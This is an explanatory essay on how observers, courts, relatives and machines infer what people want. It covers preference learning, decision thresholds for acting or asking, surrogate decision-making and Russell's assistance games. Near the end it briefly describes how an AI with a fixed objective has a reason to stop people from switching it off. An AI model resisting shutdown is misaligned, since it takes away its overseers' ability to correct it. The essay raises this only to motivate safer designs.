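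That disagreement matters most in the unclear cases. Whether an odd handle counts as a doorknob matters little, but a helper deciding whether to offer a lift to the man who stopped going to church when he moved away from his parents has to judge whether he still wants to go. Byrnes accepts that an ordinary person asked about someone's motivation would sometimes reply, "what exactly do you mean?" In those cases, more clear examples may not help.

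### Three philosophers on what could settle it

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows neither a speaker's language nor her beliefs. He proposed that the interpreter follow the principle of charity, which means reading her as mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought that if someone broke these norms all the time, the interpreter would have no grounds for attributing any beliefs or desires to her. On that view, we don't need to rule out the reversed account of Nora, because somebody who steadily pursued the opposite of her desires wouldn't count as having them.

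So Davidson's interpreter can be certain that anyone he can interpret is largely rational, but not of every desire that person has, because more than one reading may fit equally well. Davidson found this no more troubling than the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which recalls Veedrac's comparison of preferences with temperature.

In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. He proposed several constraints on the answer. For example, we should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that a person with his life history ought to have, and they should make sense of what he does. If the constraints are part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire", then Karl's desires can be deduced from the physical facts and the constraints together, though nobody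 could carry out the deduction, because nobody has all the facts. Lewis also said that if two different interpretations of Karl ever fit all the known constraints perfectly, this would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Armstrong could accept every constraint as a normative assumption and still deny that anything in the world requires us to adopt it.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour. As Armstrong quotes him, we first decide to treat something as a rational agent, then work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can then check whether the predictions succeed. Armstrong thinks that is the wrong test for a helper, because an account on which people want whatever they do, like the greedy account of Nora, also predicts their behaviour perfectly. Dennett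 has a partial defence, because his method asks what a creature *ought* to want, and nothing about Nora's situation gives her a reason to want coffee on exactly the days when someone has swapped the labels on her tins.

All three philosophers add something to the behaviour before they attribute a desire, as Armstrong says an observer must.

### People with no ranking to find

So far, the observer has assumed that Nora has a ranking and that he is unsure what it is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often have *preferential gaps*, which are pairs of options where they neither prefer one nor like both equally. Its example is someone who could stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen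 and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences.

A gap in someone's ranking is different from indifference, and it leads to different behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks a woman in this position is equally likely to prefer staying or leaving. If she has a ranking, he may find it by asking more questions. If she has none but he insists on finding one, he will take her wavering to mean that she likes the two options equally, and predict that a small bonus, such as a free flight, would settle it. It probably wouldn't if she is torn between freedom and security.

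Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the same objection to methods that estimate a person's utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score. These methods can represent uncertainty about which utility function someone has, but not about whether she has one. Spizzirri relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, these values have no correct weighting, so more data can't reveal one.

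An observer can respond by adding "she has no ranking here" to his list of hypotheses and giving it a probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to mathematical tools for this, including scores with several components and scores expressed as ranges. Spizzirri objects that such tools only postpone the problem, because a machine that acts still has to pick one option. But the woman deciding whether to emigrate also has to pick one, and an observer who says she is torn has described her correctly. The argument also depends on Berlin's view, which other philosophers dispute, and even Berlin's followers can rank some options, such as tea above coffee.

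Zhi-Xuan and colleagues further argue that a ranking is not enough because people construct preferences from reasons and values as needed. In their model, a person judges the options separately by standards such as safety or freedom, then weighs those judgements against each other where she can before deciding. If people build some of their answers on the spot, their shifting self-reports are less surprising. An observer who knows that a person prefers one country to another, but not why, will have trouble predicting what she would think of a third.

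### Learning people's mistakes along with their desires

If human observers start with assumptions about how people act on their desires, a machine could start with them too. The commonest choice in AI research is Boltzmann rationality, which says that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses what she wants. Suppose tea is worth 1 to Nora and coffee 0. She picks at random if β is 0, takes tea 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and takes it 99 per cent of the time if β is 5. If β were −1, she would take tea only 27 per cent of the time, so she would tend to choose what she doesn't want. Researchers only allow β to be zero or higher, which rules out this last possibility before they look at any data. The restriction is therefore a normative assumption, although it looks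 like a technical detail.

People fear losses, misjudge small probabilities and follow habits, so their mistakes aren't the random slips that Boltzmann rationality assumes. A machine could try to learn these biases from the data along with people's desires. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, considered whether this could work given Armstrong's theorem and concluded, "Not without more assumptions." Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) then tried it in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They had a neural network learn how a person plans, instead of telling it which biases to expect. This could produce better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained. They concluded that machines will need to combine some flexibility with some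 knowledge of known human biases.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A machine that made this assumption could guess which mistakes to expect and give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. They think the assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, unlike a preference for simplicity. It would do so by assuming that people are trying to get what they want. Armstrong doubts that this is true of everyone, since humans are often inconsistent and sometimes knowingly act against their own interests.

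Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in a machine's model of a person can make its estimate of the rewards arbitrarily wrong. They did this by constructing tiny biases that the machine doesn't know about, designed specifically to cause trouble. Under conditions they regard as reasonable, the error in the estimated rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model of people gives a better guarantee. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks approximate assumptions are enough, provided real people meet those conditions.

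Other simulations suggest that misjudging how a person is irrational harms estimates of what she wants more than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a machine given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption hurt the estimates far more than any difference between one irrationality and another. In one example, a short-sighted walker sees only a few steps ahead, so she heads for a nearby reward and never considers a better one further off. The second machine assumes she saw both, so it infers that the far one can't be worth much more to her.

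Like the observer who missed the queue at the near café, the machine can be wrong about which options someone had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in a flashy package because she couldn't judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice looks to the robot like the worst one that someone with her true desires could have made, so its estimate moves strongly towards the *opposite* of what she wants.

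### From known desires to untested ones

Even with a correct model of how Nora acts, a machine could infer little about what she wants in matters on which she has never acted. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He inferred this from other things the cousin surely values, such as his health.

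De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines do the same by extending the Bayesian theory of mind that Baker and colleagues tested with food trucks. He points out that a value, like an action, can be a means to something else the person values. If Miriam gets a flu jab, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. We can also reason the other way, from her dislike of flu to her wish for a jab she hasn't yet had.

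In his formula, an outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference she thinks it makes to other things she cares about. Suppose flu is worth −50 to Miriam, being well is worth 0, and she thinks a jab would cut her risk from 10 per cent to 4. She expects −5 without the jab and −2 with it, so the jab is worth 3 to her. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing. A method that used only her behaviour might lead to the conclusion that she enjoys injections, which would give no reason to expect her to wash her hands in flu season.

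The proposal explains how we know what people would think of a catastrophe that has never happened, which methods based on behaviour alone can't explain. But each step is still an estimate. Miriam, for example, may have had the jab because her employer required it. The chain also has to end in things people value for their own sake, and de Font-Reaulx's formula takes those as given. He has not tested the proposal on real people, and he leaves open what a machine should do when a desire rests on a false belief, as when a man smokes because he thinks it is harmless.

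### How well language models predict individuals

People constantly write about what they and others want, so language models have in effect received an enormous number of labelled examples of wanting. This is something like the training Byrnes had in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may have learned the rough meaning of many of the concepts people use to evaluate things, but they doubt that a language model alone is a good model of a human being. Several recent studies have measured how well language models predict what particular people prefer.

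In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that each receive one person's answers to more than 500 questions and then answer new questions as that person. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a news article or apply for a job, they compared each twin's answers with its human's. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that said 6 on a seven-point scale when the human said 5 would score 0.83. The correlation between the twins' and humans' answers measures how well the twins captured which people gave higher answers than others.

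| What the researchers gave the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, just random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent is only 12 points better than random answers, which got 63. Twins given hundreds of a person's own answers were barely more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, and the difference could be due to chance. The personal answers did improve the correlation, so the twins had learned something about individuals, but not much. The couples who predicted each other's ratings of dishes and kitchens also barely did better than if they had always guessed the most popular rating.

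In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested calibration as well as accuracy. They showed models how users of a Luxembourgish news site had reacted to between 3 and 72 comments, asked whether each user would like or dislike the next one, and took the probability the model gave to its answer as its confidence. A small open model with 8 billion parameters was right 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.0 per cent for a rule based only on how often the user had liked earlier comments.

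The model was also badly overconfident. Its average confidence was 75 per cent when it was right and 72 per cent when it was wrong, so its confidence was almost no help in spotting mistakes. Across its predictions, confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points on average. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter version was less accurate but also less overconfident, so bigger models aren't necessarily better calibrated.

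Training the larger model on about 57,000 reactions from other users raised its accuracy to 75.8 per cent and narrowed the gap between its confidence and accuracy to about half a percentage point. None of the people it was tested on were in the training data, so it must have learned something general about how a person's past reactions relate to the next one. This is the best evidence here that a machine can acquire shared assumptions from data and estimate how reliable they are, but it covers only one narrow task and two small models. Schwager and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, without extra training. It got 68.7 per cent right, but they couldn't check its calibration because Google doesn't give users the probabilities. As with other clicks, predicting a like doesn't reveal what the person wanted.

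Facts about a person help a model only if they bear on the question. In *PACIFIC* (2026), models answered questions about a person's tastes using preferences she had expressed on other subjects. When those preferences reflected the same personality trait as the question, accuracy rose from 46.25 to 82.5 per cent, and adding mismatched preferences lowered it again. The benchmark's preferences were already sorted by trait, but outside a benchmark the model would have to sort them itself.

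Models predict some people's preferences better than others'. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that six small models, most of them now old, predicted the political preferences of liberals better than those of conservatives or centrists. Average accuracy can hide such differences, and average preferences can also mislead. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), the correlation between individual users' rankings of chatbots and the overall ranking averaged only 0.04 under one scoring method and 0.43 under another. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but on either figure, giving everyone the most popular chatbot would disappoint many users.

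Armstrong's account of human mindreading relies on different observers reaching similar conclusions, but language models may not. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely various kinds of traveller were to choose each of 300 American airports, and ran similar tests with restaurants and products. When the researchers repeated a question, each model soon settled on the same favourites, but the models disagreed with each other, even within the same family. Different sizes of Meta's Llama model named the same five most likely destinations in fewer than 13 per cent of cases, and switching between sizes changed the answers more than describing a different traveller did. The results show that a model's consistency with itself is no evidence that it is right. The study didn't compare the answers with where people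 really fly, so it can't show which model was closest.

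## How sure one must be before acting on an estimated desire

Suppose a man is clearing space on his sister's laptop and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants an old folder deleted. Whether he should delete it depends on that probability, but also on how much good deleting it would do if he is right, how much harm it would do if he is wrong, and how easily he could ask her.

### A rule for acting and asking

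Let p be the probability that she wants the act, B the benefit to her if she does, L the loss to her if she doesn't, and c the cost of asking, such as an interruption or a delay. Doing nothing counts as 0. If her brother acts, he produces the benefit with probability p and the loss with probability 1 − p, so

value of acting = pB − (1 − p)L

This is better than doing nothing when p > L/(B + L).

If he asks, and her answer is reliable, he will act only if she wants him to. He then can't cause the loss, but he pays for the question whatever she says:

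value of asking = pB − c

Acting beats asking when pB − (1 − p)L > pB − c. The benefit cancels, because she gets it either way if she wants it. That leaves (1 − p)L < c, or

p > 1 − c/L

So he should act without asking only if the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the cost of the question.

His sister is in the next room, so he can easily ask her about the folder, and she could lose something irreplaceable if he guesses wrong. By contrast, another man is booking a flight for a friend and is 90 per cent sure that she wants a window seat. A mistake would annoy her slightly, and he would have to call her out of a meeting to ask.

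| | Deleting the files | Booking the window seat |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, loss and cost of asking | 10, 50, 1 | 10, 5, 2 |
| Value of acting at 90 per cent | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 |
| Value of asking at 90 per cent | 9 − 1 = 8 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Confidence needed to act rather than do nothing | 83 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Confidence needed to act rather than ask | 98 per cent | 60 per cent |

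With the same confidence, the brother should ask and the friend should book.

If the files were worth more, the brother would need to be surer. A loss of 500 raises the confidence he needs to 99.8 per cent, and a loss of 5,000 raises it to 99.98 per cent. The threshold approaches 100 per cent as the loss grows relative to the cost of asking, but stays below it as long as the loss is finite and asking costs something. If asking costs more than the mistake, he should never ask. Nor should he ask if she almost certainly doesn't want the folder deleted, because asking beats doing nothing only when p > c/B, which is 10 per cent here.

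Software designers have used thresholds like these for decades. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program from the 1990s that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on another task, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. If she is in a hurry, a failure to help does more harm, so the threshold can be lower.

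LookOut also did less when it had less information. If it couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it showed the whole week. Similarly, the brother could move the folder to an archive. Suppose this has a value of 9 to his sister if she wanted the folder gone and −1 if she didn't. If he is 90 per cent sure she wanted it gone, archiving has an expected value of 8.1 − 0.1 = 8, the same as asking, and he doesn't have to disturb her.

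### Bad answers, overconfidence and permission

The sister may have forgotten what is in the folder, or say yes just to be agreeable. Suppose that her answer is right with probability r, whatever she wants, and that her brother follows it. Asking is then worth

prB − (1 − p)(1 − r)L − c

If she is right 80 per cent of the time, this comes to 7.2 − 1 − 1 = 5.2, still better than the 4 he gets by deleting the folder without asking. If she is right less than about 71 per cent of the time, he does better not to ask. Less reliable answers also narrow the range of confidence in which he should ask, from between 10 and 98 per cent when her answers are always right to between 61 and 93 per cent when they are right 80 per cent of the time.

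Doctors face the same choice with diagnostic tests. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) advises them to withhold treatment when disease is unlikely, treat without testing when it is very likely, and test in between. The two thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of treatment.

A bigger worry is that the brother's 90 per cent may be too high. Students who predicted how their roommates would behave were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. If he is right only 75 per cent of the time, deleting the folder is worth 7.5 − 12.5 = −5, so he would do better to leave it alone. Asking would still be worth 6.5. He can't tell from how sure he feels whether he is overconfident, so he has a reason to ask more often than his estimate suggests.

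If he can't ask, the only threshold left is L/(B + L). That is 83 per cent for the files, so at 90 per cent he should delete them, unless he can wait. If his sister is merely on a plane, he can leave the folder alone and ask her when she lands. The only downside is the delay, whereas deleting the folder is permanent. But if she will never be able to answer, the confidence he needs depends on the ratio of the loss to the benefit, and it approaches certainty only as that ratio grows without limit.

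Being certain of what someone wants is sometimes not enough, because people often mind when others act for them without permission, even if they wanted the result. Suppose that acting without asking wrongs the sister by some amount k, whatever she wants. Acting then beats asking only when (1 − p)L + k < c. If k is larger than c, asking is better even when p = 1. Medical law takes this approach to operations on conscious adults. In 1914 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates without his patient's consent commits an assault. A surgeon who was certain, correctly, that a patient wanted her appendix out would still have to ask her, because knowing what she wants doesn't give him her permission.

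### Acting only on what one knows

Many people would object to this way of setting the standard. They would say that, whatever the odds, the brother should leave his sister's files alone unless he *knows* what she wants. In *Knowledge and Action*, the philosophers Hawthorne and Stanley defend a norm of this kind, that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it.

"Knowledge and Action" draws much of its evidence from how people criticise each other. Hannah follows a hunch about which street a restaurant is on, and when it proves wrong, her friend Sarah can complain that she shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know. In another example, a prison guard has orders to shoot a prisoner if and only if the prisoner is trying to escape. The guard has to judge what another person is trying to do, and if he shoots on a baseless hunch, people will fault him even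 if the prisoner was in fact escaping.

The threshold rule can explain these verdicts too, since a baseless hunch gives a low probability and a wrongful shooting is a terrible loss. Another of their cases is harder for it to explain. A woman whose husband goes missing in a war waits five years, reasonably concludes that he is dead, and remarries. He then comes home and complains that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing he was dead. Hawthorne and Stanley think he needn't accept the excuse that her belief was justified. Perhaps so, but his complaint may show only how much he lost. It's hard to believe that she had to stay single for life in case he was alive.

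Hawthorne and Stanley's clearest case for the norm is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers you a cent for your ticket, and you reason that you should sell because you will lose and a losing ticket is worth nothing. This reasoning is absurd, even though you are 99.99 per cent likely to lose. Hawthorne and Stanley's explanation is that you don't know you will lose. A simpler explanation is that the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. But they also imagine an offer of $5 for a ticket worth $2. You should accept that offer, yet "I will lose" is still a bad reason for selling. The threshold rule therefore applies to what people do, and the norm to their reasons for doing it.

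They also use that distinction to answer the main counterexample, which Stephen Schiffer put to them. A driver comes to a fork, can't phone or check a map, and thinks it somewhat more likely that the restaurant is to the left. Surely she should go left, though she doesn't know the restaurant is there. The philosopher Schwarz makes the same objection with his own cases, and thinks we can reasonably do no more than choose an option with a fairly high chance of success and fairly small downsides. Hawthorne and Stanley agree that the driver should turn left, but say her reason should be something she does know, such as that left is more likely, or that three of the five people she asked pointed that way.

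This can change what a person does. In their example, someone who believes it will rain cancels her walk, while someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella. Similarly, the man booking the flight should reason that she very probably wants a window seat and that a mistake would matter little to her, rather than simply that she wants one. He can then book the seat without breaking the norm.

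But he now has to know the probability, and people often don't. Hawthorne and Stanley consider someone who grabs an umbrella as she rushes out, with no time to find out how likely rain is. They say she breaks the norm but has an excuse, much as a person fighting off an axe-murderer has an excuse for not sorting out the contradictions in her beliefs. Schwarz would say she needs no excuse, since by "chance" he means a person's own degree of confidence. For desires, though, the stricter view has some merit. The couples who greatly overestimated how well they had predicted each other's tastes did not know how likely they were to be right. Someone who acts on such overconfidence has made a mistake even if the act turns out well.

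### Whether the stakes change what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley treat whatever a person knows as having probability 1. If the brother knows that his sister wants the folder gone, then p = 1, and acting is better than asking, however large the loss from a mistake would be. They admit that this looks wrong, because nobody should be willing to bet on an ordinary fact regardless of the odds.

One of their answers is that whether someone knows something may depend on what is at stake. On a Friday, a woman may know that the bank will be open on Saturday if she has nothing urgent to do there. If a lot depends on her getting there before Monday, the same evidence may not be enough for her to know it. This answer doesn't help with bets that have extreme odds but tiny stakes, such as three dollars against a million-millionth of a penny. They would accept that someone who knows should take those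 bets. Their second answer is that a person can act correctly on one occasion and still show a worrying disposition, because someone so ready to bet everything will sooner or later do so when he is wrong.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath connect knowledge with stakes more directly, and they allow that people can know things with a probability below 1. Roughly, if you know something, your best option is whichever would be best if it were true. If the friend wants a window seat, the man's best option is to book one. That is still his best option when he is only 90 per cent sure, so he may know that she wants one. If the sister wants the folder deleted, the brother's best option is to delete it, but at 90 per cent he should ask first. He therefore doesn't know that she wants it deleted, even though he is as sure as the man booking the seat.

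Hawthorne and Stanley think this account gets the explanation backwards. When we explain why the woman shouldn't put off her trip to the bank, we say that she doesn't know it will be open. The account instead uses the irrationality of putting off the trip to explain why she doesn't know. They also point out that, on this account, someone could know each of two things without knowing both. Suppose a person is 90 per cent sure that each of two laws is in force and 80 per cent sure that both are, and that the act she is considering would bring a £10 fine under each. If one fine wouldn't change her mind but two would, she could count as knowing that each law is in force, but not that both are.

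It's also strange that the brother could stop knowing what his sister wants because the files turned out to be valuable, when neither her wishes nor his evidence has changed. But even if knowledge works that way, it doesn't give him a new way to decide. To find out whether he knows, he would first have to compare the value of deleting with the value of asking, and that comparison is already enough to decide what to do.

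### When the person cannot speak

A car accident in Missouri in January 1983 left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state, with reflexes but no sign of awareness. Doctors fed her through a tube and thought she could live another thirty years. Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding, which would cause her death, but the staff refused without a court's approval. About a year before the accident, Cruzan had told a housemate in a serious conversation that she wouldn't want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. The trial court thought this suggested she would want the feeding to stop, but Missouri's highest court found the evidence too unreliable.

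In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that Missouri could insist on "clear and convincing" evidence that Nancy Cruzan would have wanted life-sustaining treatment withdrawn. They explained that a standard of proof sets both how confident a court must be and who bears the risk of error. If a court wrongly keeps a patient alive, new evidence or a medical advance may still allow the mistake to be corrected, but nobody can correct the mistake of wrongly letting her die. In the terms of the threshold rule, the majority regarded L as much larger than B.

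Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that, from the patient's point of view, a mistake in either direction is irrevocable, because a later decision can't give back the years she spent in a condition she would have hated. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the court needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of her wishes before letting her die. If wrongly ending a life is three times as bad as wrongly prolonging it, the court needs to be more than 75 per cent sure.

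Brennan also objected that Missouri demanded proof only from people who wanted treatment to stop. The Missouri court had ignored testimony from Cruzan's mother and sister, and he cited surveys in which between 9 and 23 per cent of Americans had put treatment instructions in writing. A state that insists on something close to a written directive still makes mistakes, and nearly all of them consist of continuing treatment that the patient would have refused.

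Statistics could have helped Cruzan's parents argue for stopping her feeding. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, cite a national survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Cruzan's condition was not quite the same, but we could still use 75 per cent as the prior probability that she would have wanted the feeding to stop. If people who would want it to stop are four times as likely as people who would not to say what Cruzan said to her housemate, the odds rise from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. That would justify stopping unless wrongly ending a life is more than twelve times as bad as wrongly prolonging it.

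The majority would probably not have accepted this argument, because they wanted evidence of what Cruzan herself had wished. Like the odds in the lottery, the survey figure makes a conclusion likely without giving anyone knowledge about the particular case. Here the knowledge norm describes better than the threshold rule how people think about evidence, but that doesn't show that courts are right to think that way.

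### Proving what a defendant intended

Criminal courts require more proof than the Cruzan court did, and they often have to judge a state of mind. In American and English trials, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt both what the defendant did and any intent the offence requires.

| Standard of proof | Where courts use it | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Ordinary civil disputes | Both sides, about equally |
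| Clear and convincing evidence | Deportation, committing someone to a mental hospital, ending parental rights, Cruzan's case | Mostly the side seeking the change |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | Mostly the prosecution |

A man who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's coat is a thief only if he meant to steal it. Jurors can't observe his intent, so they have to infer it from evidence such as whether his own coat looked similar or whether he cut out the name tag. They can ask him, but he has an obvious reason to lie, so his answer is less useful than a laptop owner's answer about her files. Intent also differs slightly from desire. A burglar who intends to break a window might prefer to find it open.

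Courts generally avoid turning "reasonable doubt" into a percentage. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent. Someone who thought it a hundred times as bad would need 99 per cent. At either threshold, jurors may send a man to prison on an estimate of what was in his mind. The law can set such a high standard because letting him go is a tolerable default. For a patient like Cruzan there may be no tolerable default, and a high standard can lead to the outcome she feared.

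### How well relatives predict

Most American states tell doctors to turn to a relative or other surrogate when a patient can't decide and hasn't named someone to decide for them. The surrogate is supposed to make a *substituted judgement*, the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into an estimate of what the patient would have chosen and a claim that doing what she would have chosen is right.

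Unconscious patients can't say whether their relatives have judged their wishes correctly, so researchers give hypothetical cases to healthy or less seriously ill people and their surrogates. In one case, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart her heart if it stops. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than those whom the law would have appointed.

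Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists agreement rates from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. The evidence is less clear on whether discussing preferences helps. The review found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But in a 1994 study by Sulmasy and colleagues, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. Surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* drew confidence from past conversations, but their confidence isn't evidence that they are right.

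A high accuracy rate can also hide a failure to identify the few people who want something different from the rest. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was only 0.18.

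Whether surrogates' average accuracy of 68 per cent is good enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. It passes the 50 per cent threshold for the two mistakes Brennan considered equally bad. If one mistake is three times as bad as the other, the threshold for risking the worse one rises to 75 per cent, and a typical surrogate's word isn't enough by itself. Some surrogates have better evidence than most, such as a daughter who has heard her father refuse the same treatment twice. Doctors who continue treatment until they are sure also risk a mistake, because some patients would have refused it.

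Even a patient's earlier answer is not perfectly reliable. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their end-of-life care preferences in ways that are hard to predict. Hospitals also don't always follow the wishes they could have known. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which patients' expressed preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time.

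### Software that predicts patients' wishes

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient could replace the surrogate. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if the treatment offered at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Many of these scenarios were easier than the rest, which is probably why the surrogates did better than 68 per cent.

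In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, a *patient preference predictor*, which would use large surveys to estimate what people who share a patient's age, religion, education and other traits tend to want. Critics objected that this fails to respect the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that a decision should reflect her own values rather than statistics about people like her. This objection resembles legal concerns about survey evidence. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded by proposing to train a language model on material by or about the patient herself.

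So far the evidence for personal predictors is thin. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet finished a detailed prototype. Another team, which included two of their critics, has built something similar using different methods and reported accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Relatives are about as accurate, though the studies used different questions and are hard to compare.

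One objection to these predictors is that they reason from past cases, and so can't be certain what a patient would want. Earp and colleagues point out that no method can. The patient may die without ever confirming the prediction, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her mind. They conclude that researchers should compare the available methods, for example by testing predictions on people who are close to losing the ability to decide. This seems right, because relatives have to guess as well, and requiring certainty only from the software would leave patients with their relatives' guesses even when the software's were more accurate.

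Calibration matters as well as accuracy. A well-calibrated predictor could show a family that one prediction is 95 per cent likely to be right and another only 55, whereas a relative's yes or no comes with no such probability. The family could rely on the first prediction and treat the second as an open question. But the probabilities wouldn't measure how much worse one mistake would be than the other. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on a guess about what she would have chosen. A major theme of the interviews was that the surrogate should make the final decision, whatever the patient's preferences were.

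## How an AI can act while unsure what people want

Nobody could ask Nancy Cruzan what she wanted, but most machines serve people who can answer questions, or who can at least switch the machine off when it gets something wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has based a proposal for safe AI on people's ability to do these things.

AI designers usually give a machine a fixed objective and build it to achieve that objective as well as it can. Russell thinks this is dangerous, because people can't write down everything they care about. Such a machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Russell proposes three alternative principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can, it starts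 out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

### Assistance games

Assistance games express these principles mathematically. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches her.

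In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she knows that the machine is learning and can therefore teach it, as Rohin Shah points out. The machine also has to choose between learning more and helping now. If it doesn't know whether Nora wants tea or coffee, it can make one of them, ask her, or wait to see which tin she opens.

An AI learns from a person's action only by comparing it with what they would have done if they had wanted something else. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the machine's belief after each action therefore depends on the person's whole policy, not just on the action it saw. For example, if Nora keeps the tins for two drinks in one cupboard, she will open it whichever drink she wants, so the machine learns nothing about her choice when she does.

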